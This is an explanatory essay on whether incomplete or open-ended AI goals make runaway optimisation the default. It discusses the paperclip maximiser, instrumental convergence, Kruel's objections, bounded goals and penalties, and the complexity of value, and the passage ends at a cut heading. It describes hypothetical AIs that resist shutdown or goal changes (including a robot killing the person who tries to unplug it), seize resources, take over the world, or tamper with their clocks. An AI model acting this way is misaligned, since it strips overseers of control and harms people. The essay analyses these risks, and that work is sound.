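# Complete and incomplete goal specifications in AI: whether leaving limits unstated makes runaway optimisation the default

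## The paperclip maximiser and what a goal specification contains

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which is so capable that it turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories. Nobody in the story intends this, and the machine has no ill will towards anyone. Writers on AI risk treat it as the extreme case of runaway optimisation, which means pursuing a goal with ever more resources, past the point its designers wanted, at the expense of other things. Some think something like it happens whenever somebody gives a powerful system a goal and forgets to state the limits, while others think it depends on a goal that no competent engineer would write down.

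Much of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the goal. A system's objective is what its designers build or train it to achieve. Its specification is everything the designers convey about what the system should do, including the objective and any limits on how the system may pursue it.

### Bostrom's story

The best-known version of the paperclip maximiser comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first uses paperclips to illustrate his claim that such a machine need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He later describes a well-meaning team of programmers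 who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip manufacturing facilities.

The paper moves from the goal to the factories in a single sentence, so the reasoning that connects them has to come from elsewhere. The goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, though it is easy to misremember it as having no stated quantity. The story therefore doesn't show, by itself, that an AI would treat an order with no stated quantity as an order for the maximum.

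According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, many people took the lesson of the example to be that humans gave the machine the wrong goal. The entry credits the first mention of the example to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since explained that he meant a case where humans gave the machine some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to us. A fuller specification is an obvious remedy for the failure in Bostrom's version. It may do much less for the failure in Yudkowsky's, because the machine ends up pursuing a goal its designers never wrote.

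### From a goal to a plan

Treating the objective as a function that gives every possible outcome a score helps explain why a paperclip goal might lead to factories in space. Economists call this a utility function. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives one in which the score depends only on paperclips, rising in proportion to their number multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand paperclips that last a year score the same as five hundred that last two.

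Actions have uncertain results, so the machine cannot simply pick the best outcome. It has to weigh the score of each outcome by the probability that a given plan leads there, and add up the results. If $U(o)$ is the score of outcome $o$, and $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of that outcome under plan $\pi$, the expected value of the plan is

$$E[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

and an agent that maximises expected value chooses the plan for which this sum is largest. Suppose the score is just the number of paperclips. One plan yields 1,000 for certain. Another has an even chance of yielding 3,000 and otherwise yields none, for an expected value of 1,500. The maximiser takes the gamble. It would take it just the same if failure meant flooding the town, provided the flood did not cost it paperclips.

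The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an advanced AI would choose in this way. He cites a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximises some expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite itself to remove such flaws. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about a related argument concerning incoherent beliefs, since an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by holding a few such beliefs. The theorem also does not determine what an agent prefers, and an agent with consistent preferences could prefer a small, tidy workshop to a galaxy of paperclips.

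Grant the maximiser and the paperclip function, though, and three sorts of behaviour follow fairly directly.

A paperclip maximiser would seek resources, because paperclips need metal, machinery and power. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* argues that if for every plan there is another that uses one more joule and yields slightly more expected paperclips, then no plan that leaves a joule unused can be the best one. Taking more resources has to be better than the best alternative, not just useful. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you would still buy the $400 one. The maximiser's obvious alternative is to buy wire and obey the law. Arbital supposes that unrestrained expansion would yield $10^{55}$ paperclips, and if trading with humans yields fewer, the maximiser does not trade. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the machine could win a contest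 with humans. Bostrom allows that agents that can't gather resources easily, or that have rivals of similar power, may often find that the drawbacks of expansion outweigh the benefits.

A paperclip maximiser would also try to keep running. The standard illustration, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot that scores outcomes by how many games of chess it wins against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans in which someone unplugs it score badly. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, plans that kill the roboticist score well, because the scoring function has no penalty for murder. The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser with years of production ahead of it. As Bostrom points out, the argument requires a goal that extends into the future. Even then, a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy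 if others can continue the work.

Finally, the machine would resist changes to its goal. Suppose the programmers decide that the world has enough paperclips and propose to switch the machine to staples. The machine has to judge that proposal by its current goal function, and a future devoted to staples contains few paperclips. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom uses this argument as grounds for hope, since a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal can be relied on to keep it. The argument applies equally to bad goals, which is why he thinks the choice of the first one matters so much. An agent might still simplify its goal to save storage, or adopt a new one that potential partners can inspect, so that they trust it to keep a bargain.

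Omohundro named these tendencies the "basic AI drives", and added others, such as making copies and improving one's own algorithms. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) uses the same form of argument for each drive. For example, a machine that aims to play good chess should do whatever improves its chess, and extra resources would improve it, so the machine should acquire them. The same reasoning applies when chess is replaced with another goal. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, because those means make success more likely for many goals in many situations. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return without having a drive to do so, and a maximiser could likewise collect energy without a separate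 desire for it.

### What an ordinary order leaves out

Now take an order that a real factory might receive: "Make paperclips, standard size, boxed in hundreds." It describes the product well enough. It leaves out nearly everything about the making:

- how many to make, and so when to stop
- when the customer needs them
- how much the factory may spend on wire, labour and machines
- where the work is to happen, and whether the factory may take over the car park or the neighbour's land
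- how much electricity it may draw, and from whom
- that the factory must keep to the law, for instance by paying for the steel
- that nobody should get hurt, on the premises or downstream of them

A foreman who receives this order assumes that the customer objects to theft, even though the order leaves this out. He fills such gaps from usual practice, last month's order and the fact that no customer wants a billion paperclips, and he phones the customer if he is unsure.

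Leaving something unstated has a different effect in a scoring function. Suppose someone turns the order into the rule "score each outcome by the number of standard paperclips in it". Everything on the list then has zero weight. A million paperclips score the same whether the river is clean or poisoned, and if poisoning it yields one extra paperclip, that outcome scores higher. The rule is an underspecified goal, one that omits things its designers care about.

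But somebody had to choose "more paperclips are always better" as the way to turn the order into a function. Another rule could give a score of 1 if the customer's usual monthly quantity leaves the loading bay and 0 if it does not. This rule doesn't mention the river either, but it gives no reward for a second month's worth of paperclips. When an order leaves out the quantity, which rule a machine ends up with depends on how its designers, or its training, convert the order into something it can pursue.

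### Length, bounds and completeness

The two rules differ in one respect and agree in another, but discussions of the paperclip maximiser tend not to separate these respects. At least three properties of a goal are involved.

One is the length of its description. "As many paperclips as possible" takes five words, and people often blame the disaster on that simplicity.

A goal is bounded if limited output, time or resources can fully satisfy it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives a stricter definition, which requires that optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort, be enough to satisfy the goal as fully as possible. "As many paperclips as possible" doesn't meet this definition because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time. It is an open-ended goal, meaning that more is always better.

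The remaining property is completeness, meaning whether the goal includes everything its designers care about.

The length of a goal specification and whether the goal is bounded vary independently. Bostrom's example of a short bounded goal is "to make 32 paperclips", where a thirty-third adds nothing to the score. (He also asks whether a maximiser that can never be quite sure of its count would stop at 32, and in later work he raises the same question about a run of one million.) A long open-ended goal could be a two-hundred-page specification for a paperclip plant, with tolerances for the wire, rules on noise and drainage, and a final clause requiring the plant to raise output every year for as long as it can. The extra pages rule out many particular harms, but they don't give the plant a goal it could ever finish.

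| Goal | Description | Bounded? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | short | no | no |
| 32 paperclips | short | yes | no |
| The plant specification with rising output | long | no | only if its authors missed nothing |
| A supply contract with quantity, deadline, budget and safety rules | long | yes | only if its authors missed nothing |
| A flourishing civilisation, with all that humans value in it | long | no | yes, by assumption |

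Arbital includes the goal in the last row among its examples, and notes that an agent pursuing it would also seek matter and energy, since more resources would support a slightly larger and happier civilisation. The agent seeks resources because the goal is open-ended, which doesn't make the goal bad. This becomes harmful when the goal function leaves out things the resources were already serving. The paperclip maximiser has a goal that is both open-ended and very incomplete, and enough power to act on it. The goal's brevity matters mainly as a sign of incompleteness, since five words are unlikely to include everything people care about.

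This also explains why replies to the story often address different questions. The objection that a real order would come with a deadline and an energy budget is about bounds, while the answer that the designers are sure to forget something is about completeness. Both could be right about the same machine. An order for 32 paperclips by noon limits quantity and time but doesn't forbid taking the wire from a lorry's brakes, and that omission could kill the driver without threatening the planet.

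### What "default" could mean

The disputed claim is usually that runaway optimisation, or catastrophe more generally, is the default. People use "default" in at least three ways.

Sometimes "default" refers to what most possible designs would do. Arbital's version considers goals written as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, excluding those that no realistic machine could work with. The question is whether the best plans for at least 90% of the remaining goals would fall in some class, such as plans that acquire resources. The threshold is arbitrary, and the answer rests on intuition because nobody carries out the count. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses this sense when he tests Bostrom's 2014 claim about the "default outcome" of superintelligence on an agent whose desires are picked at random. The theorems on power-seeking also fit most naturally here, though Thorstad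 disputes their significance in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Arbital says explicitly that a claim of this kind concerns the space of possible agents and does not predict what any particular laboratory will build.

Other writers do use "default" to predict what developers will build. In his 2020 post *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth estimated a chance of about 10% that AI would turn out aligned with human values if development continued on its current course. More recent uses are more optimistic. The blogger agarriga argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that developers are basically already getting systems that do what their users intend. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* contends that the paperclip picture assumed a design that developers did not adopt. They trained models to imitate human writing and then shaped them with feedback,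 so the essay treats partial alignment as the expected result. This does not contradict a claim about most possible designs, since nearly all the goals one could write down might be dangerous even if training on human text keeps producing the few that are not.

"Default" also has a conditional sense, in which something happens unless someone takes special care to prevent it. Omohundro defines his drives this way, as tendencies that a system will act upon "unless something explicitly contradicts them". In this sense, a car parked on a hill rolls down by default, although a handbrake prevents it. Similarly, it can be true that an open-ended goal runs away unless somebody limits it, even if everyone who places an order routinely does so. The question is then whether the limits people ordinarily state, such as a deadline or a budget, are strong enough to prevent runaway optimisation.

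## The view that real design goals carry their own limits

In 2010 and 2011, Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, argued that nobody could build a machine capable of turning the world into paperclips without first writing a very detailed specification. He thought a specification that detailed would almost certainly include a stopping point.

Kruel was answering the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found. A few days earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had summarised the institute's argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his summary, the institute held that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast. It also held that the vast majority of possible minds don't fit human values well enough to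 keep humans around, and that the resulting AI would probably be one of them. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejected the premises. In his post *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), Kruel asked the institute to set out its reasoning with probabilities, so that outsiders could put in their own numbers. He developed his own objection in the comments and restated it in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011).

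### The argument in steps

Kruel never laid the argument out in order. Pieced together from the posts and his comments, it goes roughly like this:

1. To become dangerous, a machine has to improve itself far beyond its starting ability.
2. To improve itself, it has to measure each change against a specification of what it should produce, and it can improve only as far as that specification is detailed.
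3. A specification that detailed contains many restrictions.
4. A machine has no urge to expand unless its builders, or something like evolution, put one there.
5. Disaster therefore needs builders who can make a world-conquering machine and yet forget to bound its use of time, space and energy.
6. Self-improvement is the largest and most complicated part of the design, so builders are more likely to fail at that than at the bounds.

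Kruel concluded that most projects would produce a machine that never gets very far, or one that stops.

Suppose a paperclip machine rewrites its own planning software. To tell whether the new version is better, it has to compare what the two versions produce, so it needs a test of what makes a good paperclip. Kruel expected the people who wrote the test to write the limits as well. If they could tell an AI what a paperclip is, he asked, why couldn't they tell it to make ten rather than infinitely many?

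Kruel contrasted paperclips with the digits of pi. The definition of pi fits on one line, so the goal "compute as many digits of pi as possible" needs hardly any specification, and it has no bounds. He argued that even without bounds, such a machine would have no intrinsic reason to take over the universe to compute faster, and he expected most machines with simple goals to "just bob up and down as slowly as possible". Paperclips take much more describing, and for them he relied on the description including limits. His arguments for simple and complicated goals are therefore separate, and one could be wrong even if the other is right.

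### What a detailed specification restricts

Detail about the product, as in the two-hundred-page specification for a paperclip plant, doesn't limit the quantity. Clauses on wire thickness or the number of bends rule out bad paperclips but don't specify how many good ones to make. A stricter test could even make the machine use more steel, since more of its output would fail.

Kruel's own example has this problem. He pointed out that a machine tasked with making paperclips shouldn't make shoes, which restricts the kind of product. When a commenter saw no discrepancy to explain, Kruel said he had meant boundaries on space and resources. His question about the ten paperclips is stronger than the premise it was meant to support. Anyone who can define a paperclip can surely write "ten", but the definition doesn't contain the number, so someone still has to think of adding it.

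The builders probably don't need to supply so much detail, either. One commenter objected that if you tell a general intelligence to make paperclips and it doesn't know what they are, it will find out. Kruel replied that he didn't think anyone was working on such a machine, and that if the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) already included superhuman skill at self-improvement, there was nothing left to argue about. He later wrote that he and his critics had meant fundamentally different things by AGI. On this point the critics' view has held up better, since a current language model can describe a paperclip in some detail although nobody wrote it a specification.

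Chess is a harder case for Kruel. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he asked why no learning algorithm had yet taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did that in 2017 by playing against itself, with each game scored as a win, draw or loss. That very short objective was enough for it to become much stronger than the best human players, at least in a domain where a program can check its results with little computation.

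The rules of chess do not limit how much electricity a program can use. AlphaZero was still limited, because DeepMind's engineers chose the number of processors and decided when to stop training. This fits Kruel's general picture of how engineers work, but the limits did not come from the detail of the objective.

### Whether a machine expands without an urge to

Kruel agreed with the institute that an AI won't care about humans unless someone makes it care. He thought the same reasoning applied to conquest, so a machine that starts out indifferent to everything its builders left out should be as indifferent to taking over galaxies as it is to people.

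His critics answered that expansion is useful and caring about humans mostly isn't. One said that you don't have to tell an AI to improve itself, because nearly any task gives it a reason to. Another gave the example of a machine that hijacks other people's computers to find a cure for cancer sooner. This is instrumental convergence again, and it also defeats the pi example if the machine chooses plans by expected score, since more processors mean more digits. Such a machine would have a reason to expand even though, as Kruel said, it has no *intrinsic* interest in the universe.

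Kruel, though, seems to have been imagining a different kind of machine from his critics. A commenter under *What I would like the SIAI to publish* described his as an AI that completes an assigned task and then displays a prompt, and theirs as one whose purpose is to keep maximising a function. An ordinary program for computing pi is closer to what Kruel imagined. It prints digits until it runs out of memory, and it never tries to buy more because no part of it compares plans. If powerful AI systems were like that, his premise would be true of them.

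The kind of machine people build depends partly on what they want from it. A commenter on the 2011 post pointed out that real trading programs and search engines don't idle, because their owners want quick results and build them accordingly. This is a reason to doubt that people would build a machine that bobs up and down as slowly as possible, but it is little evidence about whether a machine would keep expanding, since a fast program can still finish.

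In *Otto Barten's shortform*, Barten gives a version of Kruel's idea that avoids the difficulty. He argues that an AI with an easily met goal, such as fetching a coffee, has no incentive to improve itself indefinitely and only needs to be about as clever as a simple-minded waiter. The easy goal provides the restraint, so it doesn't matter whether the machine plans. Barten still expects somebody to build a maximiser eventually, unless regulation or a successful technical intervention prevents it.

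### Restrictions the goal lacks

Kruel also considered an AI whose builders tell it to become as good as possible at Formula 1, so that it is faster than any human driver. He asked how it could be clever enough to teach itself to race but fail to notice that the sport has rules, and why it would keep improving once it had beaten everyone.

The reply was that an agent has no reason to invent restrictions that its goal doesn't contain. The machine could obey every rule of Formula 1 and still do something terrible. The rules forbid interfering with other drivers during a race, but they don't cover making a fortune in the financial markets, buying the rival teams and sacking their best drivers. They also don't cover releasing a virus that halves the reaction speed of every human being.

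The virus would break other laws, and a specification could include those, but somebody would have to add them. (Kruel also thought that a machine this clever ought to understand what its builders meant, an argument that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore later developed.) Kruel's question about stopping is harder to dismiss. His example combines a bounded goal, "faster than any human driver", with an open-ended one, "as good as possible", and only the second gives the machine a reason to keep improving.

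Even stating a quantity may not be enough to limit what a machine does. One comment in the thread describes Clip, a machine programmed to produce 100 paperclips, but whose scoring function requires that the universe contain 100 more paperclips than when Clip started. So Clip makes the paperclips, surrounds them with the best defences it can devise, and sends out probes to destroy anything that might ever damage one. The instruction limits the number of paperclips, but not how far or for how long the machine must act to keep them safe. Kruel could fairly reply that he had asked for limits on space and time as well.

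### Where builders are likelier to fail

Kruel argued that faulty software usually fails to do its job, so a seriously flawed AI should fail to become powerful. He accused his critics of cherry-picking the one case in which everything works except the part that makes the machine stop.

A commenter replied that a lot of faulty software does its job quite well. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of its reserved memory, are a major source of security holes, and they reach customers because the programs that contain them work well enough to release. This seems right, particularly for missing limits. Testing removes the faults that stop a program from doing what the testers look for. A factory controller with no cap on production would behave perfectly in a test with only enough wire for 500 clips.

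There is also a problem with what the comparison can show. Let $S$ be the event that a project achieves dangerous self-improvement, and $M$ the event that its machine lacks an effective limit. If disaster requires both, then

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(S)\,P(M \mid S)$$

Kruel's claim that self-improvement is hard is a reason to think that $P(S)$ is small, but not that $P(M \mid S)$ is small. This distinction matters more as the number of attempts grows. If 1,000 projects try and 990 fail, the failures are harmless, but we can't infer from them whether the other ten machines have limits.

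One of Kruel's critics thought that nobody at the time could claim more than about 95 to 99% confidence that a goal system would work properly. If each of the ten projects has a 5% chance of lacking an effective limit, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lacks such a limit is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With a 1% chance each, it is still nearly 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show how self-improvement could be by far the most likely point of failure for each project while the overall risk remained serious.

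Kruel told this critic that he agreed with everything in the comment and wasn't denying a considerable risk. He had wanted to dispute the claim that virtually all paths lead to destruction. He also suggested that harmless outcomes might greatly outnumber harmful ones, but that depends on how one counts possible designs.

### One limit can exclude many plans

A common objection to limits is that they have to list everything the designers don't want, and that no list could be long enough. But a limit doesn't have to be a list. If $\Pi$ is the set of plans open to the machine and $e(\pi)$ is the energy that plan $\pi$ uses, a budget of 100 kilowatt-hours leaves only

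$$\{\pi \in \Pi : e(\pi) \le 100\ \text{kWh}\}$$

An energy budget excludes every plan that would exceed it, including plans nobody has thought of. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 9 kilowatt-hours even with perfect efficiency, so a budget of about 100 kilowatt-hours could lift perhaps 11 kilograms. That rules out paperclip factories in space, even though the designers never mentioned space. A deadline or a boundary around a building works the same way.

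Harm and energy use are only loosely related. An email uses almost no energy but might persuade someone to use a great deal, and a self-copying device might need very little to get started. The designers could count the energy that other people and machines use as a result of the plan, but then they have to decide how far to trace its effects. Strict limits of this sort soon forbid everything useful. A machine that must not affect anything outside its box can't produce a result that someone outside can see. A limit of ten atoms moved per hour would be extremely safe, but the machine's owner would get nothing from it and would soon raise the limit.

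So a single limit can rule out an enormous number of plans, but that number is a poor guide to how much danger is left.

### Making harm a bad bargain

A 2022 version of the case begins with a familiar game in which one player proposes a goal for a powerful AI and the other describes how the AI could kill everyone while obeying the letter of that goal. The first player adds a limit, the second finds a loophole, and they continue until the first gives up. The game shows that limits are hopeless, as people often conclude, only if the probability of disaster stays high however many limits are added. If it falls from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the added limits are fixing the goal, and giving up early is a mistake.

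Limits also make the loopholes harder to use. Overpowering humanity is difficult, and doing it within a month without killing anyone is much more difficult. An early system might be unable to do it. On this view, a limit doesn't have to close every loophole. The machine wants control over humanity only as a means to more paperclips, so a limit works if taking control would hinder that goal more than help it.

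The size of the penalty this requires is easy to work out. Let $U_n$ be the score from running the factory normally, and $U_t$ the score from a takeover. Suppose the takeover has a probability $p$ of killing someone, and the designers deduct $D$ points if that happens. Ignoring accidents at the factory for now, the machine prefers to run it normally when

$$U_n > U_t - pD \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad D > \frac{U_t - U_n}{p}$$

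If the score stops rising at a million paperclips, a takeover gains less than a million points over a factory that makes any paperclips. With $p = 0.5$, a deduction of 2 million points is enough to deter any takeover plan with at least that chance of a death, including plans the designers never imagined.

Penalties are much easier to set when the goal is bounded. Without the cap, the takeover might be worth Arbital's $10^{55}$ paperclips, so the deduction has to be around $2 \times 10^{55}$. But an ordinary factory also has some chance of killing someone, say one in a thousand, if only through a road accident during a delivery. With the smaller deduction, this risk lowers the machine's expected score by 2,000 points out of a million, and it keeps working. With the larger one, the risk lowers the expected score by $2 \times 10^{52}$ points, and the machine's best plan is to shut the factory.

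The 2022 version combines several limits in a single order. The machine should make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without directly or indirectly causing a death or shortening the lives of any group of people by more than ten years. Some of these limits make up for weaknesses in others. The deadline alone wouldn't stop the machine from releasing self-copying devices that carry on after it shuts down, but those devices would eventually kill someone, which would violate the clause on deaths. That clause might permit freezing everybody harmlessly, but after a year the machine has no reason to keep them frozen.

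Adding limits helps less than it seems to if they all fail in the same way. If a red brick wall has a 50% chance of being breached, adding a blue brick wall doesn't lower the chance to 25%, because anything that gets through the red wall will also get through the blue one. Limits written by the same people are likely to share blind spots. The best reply to this objection is that some limits hold whatever method the machine uses. For example, hardly any invention would let an army conquer medieval France in one second, including preparation. But a useful machine needs more than a second, and a limit of a year leaves much more room for methods nobody foresaw.

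Limits also make a system less useful for some jobs. An AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning. In Kruel's thread, a commenter said that nobody applies for a grant to make 100 paperclips, but people do apply for money to dominate the stock market or cure death. *Bounded AI might be viable* argues that the biggest laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, aren't interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded. If so, we can't assume that commercial goals will have tight bounds just because engineers know how to write them.

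Even a loose bound would help. A cap of a trillion paperclips is more than any market could absorb, yet it reduces the most a takeover could yield from $10^{55}$ paperclips to $10^{12}$, a factor of $10^{43}$. It would be odd for a company to refuse a limit so far above what it could sell.

All this assumes that the machine ends up with the goal its designers wrote. A system with a deadline might instead learn to tamper with its clock, and the 2022 version accepts that getting the goal into the machine is a separate problem. It also claims to rule out only the destruction or subjugation of humanity, so most of these arguments could hold for a machine that still hurts a lot of people by accident.

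*Where I'm at with AI risk* asks why an AI that learns its goals in training wouldn't learn constrained, human-like ones, given that killing everyone would presumably earn a massive penalty. The question is reasonable, but no training run can include the event itself, so the restraint has to carry over from the smaller or simulated harms that developers do penalise.

### Which premises survive

Self-improvement doesn't need a detailed specification, and a detailed description of a product doesn't limit its production. The claim that a machine won't expand without a built-in urge is true of programs that don't compare plans and of goals that are easy to finish, but it is false of a capable planner with an open-ended goal. Self-improvement may well be so difficult that most projects fail, but that doesn't make the successful ones safe.

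Kruel's strongest surviving point is that builders who can define a paperclip can also specify a quantity, a deadline and an energy budget, and that the classic paperclip disaster requires those limits to be missing or ineffective. This gives some reason to expect competent builders to include them. Whether the limits then work may depend on whether they are part of the machine's goal or separate rules that it can benefit from evading.

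## The view that whatever a goal leaves out is sacrificed

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) answered proposals of this kind three years before Kruel raised his objection. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful optimiser will sacrifice anything its goal leaves out whenever doing so improves its score. Adding conditions doesn't fix this, he argued, because people can't foresee which of their values the next plan will violate. He illustrated the argument with a story about a fire, which has no AI in it. In May 2024 he added a note saying that the story concerns how much a machine would need to value, not what it could understand.

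### The burning house

Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to reset until a coin lands heads, and then toss the coin, you will see heads.

You can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If outcome $x$ would ordinarily have probability $p(x)$, and the device resets it with probability $r(x)$, then your chance of ending up with $x$ is proportional to

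$$p(x)\,(1 - r(x))$$

With reset probabilities of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times in 100.

The device doesn't take instructions in English. You hold up a photograph of your mother so its scanners can find her, then make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and every setting makes a reset almost certain if anyone presses it. A burning beam crushes you as you reach for the button.

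If you rule out explosions by penalising any outcome that scatters the building too widely, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a longer wish, which also forbids crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting until a rescue worker can carry out her body. That still leaves a nuclear weapon, which would move her even farther from the building, and a more powerful device, which could fling her out of the solar system.

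You would reject a plan to blow up a burning building with your mother inside because you foresee that she would die and don't want that, not because you have a stored rule against it. A ban on explosions records this one verdict but leaves out the value that produced it, so it doesn't rule out a plan that drops her from a window. Covering every case this way would require a verdict on every possible course of events.

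An obvious fix is to wish for your mother to survive the fire. Yudkowsky replies that you also care about her health and state of mind, so you would rather a fireman led her out than a giant purple monster seized her. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you'd prefer to avoid it. He asks whether you would also give up a convicted murderer's life, or every copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all your values would be safe, but then you wouldn't need to make a wish.

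Whether the device causes the explosion depends on how steeply its reset probabilities vary with distance. In Yudkowsky's example of a machine that spits out money, the settings make $100 ten times as likely to survive a reset as $10. If the same proportional rule applied to distance, and a rescue by firemen were ordinarily a thousand times likelier than a gas explosion that carried your mother three times as far, the device would favour the firemen by more than 300 to 1. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan it can carry out has no such bias towards ordinary events, so the story fits a strong maximiser much better than a gentle one.

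### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky's conclusion rests on the thesis that what humans care about has no short description, which is known as complexity of value. Fragility of value is the thesis that a future shaped by almost all human values but missing one could be worth very little. People often conflate the two, but either could be true without the other. A photograph of a forest takes a lot of data to describe, yet it is still recognisable after losing a few hundred pixels. A four-digit PIN is short, but it is useless if one digit is wrong.

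The usual measure of complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Pi has low complexity because a short program generates its digits. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description would capture every judgement a person would make, but expects it to be long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes truth, friendship and adventure. The article argues that the list is unlikely to fit on a page of code, because it has many items and few of them seem to have simple definitions that separate valuable cases from worthless ones. It concedes that nobody can settle the matter without a theory of what makes something valuable.

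Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test simpler descriptions of human values to argue that those values are complex. They imagine a Golem Genie that will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles from you, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The genie has practically unlimited power and follows the principles literally.

A machine told to maximise pleasure would fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience it could have. Restricting the goal to human pleasure doesn't help much. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, so a machine could alter our brains to add the maximum gloss to lying still on the ground. A machine told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to maximise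 the satisfaction of desires could rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which would be easier than reconciling billions of conflicting desires. Moral rules can conflict or fail to cover a case, and sometimes every available action harms somebody.

These examples are good evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing people value, because a world with as much pleasure as possible still strikes most of us as terrible. They are weaker evidence about how long a complete description of what people value would be. Each example shows that a theory leaves something out, but a theory with four parts might avoid them all. Muehlhauser and Helm present the examples as aids to intuition and draw on psychology and neuroeconomics for further support.

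Fragility needs its own argument. The Alignment Forum's entry *Complexity of value* compares it to a phone number: getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples of a mind with nearly all human values:

- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
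- A mind that values the feelings people enjoy, but not whether they correspond to anything, feels that it has made discoveries and helped its friends without doing either.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this is possible.)

Yudkowsky thinks that human boredom is a quirk of evolution. A typical maximiser, in his view, would explore only as much as it needed to find a good option, then repeat the best one it had found. If its utility function gave novelty no weight, even a superintelligence would have no reason to treat endless repetition as a mistake.

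Yudkowsky says that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most harm, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no wish smaller than an entire morality is safe. Sympathy may be very complicated, but if a species with only part of our values could be a friend, then some incomplete sets of values are much less dangerous than others.

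### Why omitted variables go to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that people may care about one of those variables.

An optimiser pushes an omitted variable to an extreme only when changing it improves something the objective includes. Suppose a paperclip plant can make 100 extra clips with each megalitre of water it takes from a river that holds 50. A plant that maximises clips takes all 50. Giving the river some weight in the objective may not save it. If each megalitre left behind scores the same as 90 clips, the plant still does best by draining the river, and at 110 clips it does best by taking nothing. A rule that 30 megalitres must stay would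 work better than either weight, although it includes no account of why rivers matter.

Russell's "often" also leaves room for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* tests his sentence on an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15, innovative methods 30, dominating the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world $10^{60}$. An AI that maximises widgets prefers to take over the world. An AI whose goal is to make 15 can use efficient production, and has no obvious reason to push anything else to an extreme.

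But production varies by chance. If $w$ is the number of widgets and the AI loses $(w-15)^2$ points for missing the target, its expected score under policy $\pi$ is

$$E[-(w-15)^2 \mid \pi] = -\operatorname{var}(w \mid \pi) - \left(E[w \mid \pi] - 15\right)^2$$

The second term is zero once average production is 15. The first improves whenever the AI makes production more predictable, for instance by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. So the AI pushes the variance unusually low. But much less is at stake. If ordinary production has a standard deviation of 2 widgets, perfect control gains at most 4 points, so even a modest penalty for seizing the suppliers would outweigh the gain.

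### Lists of prohibitions

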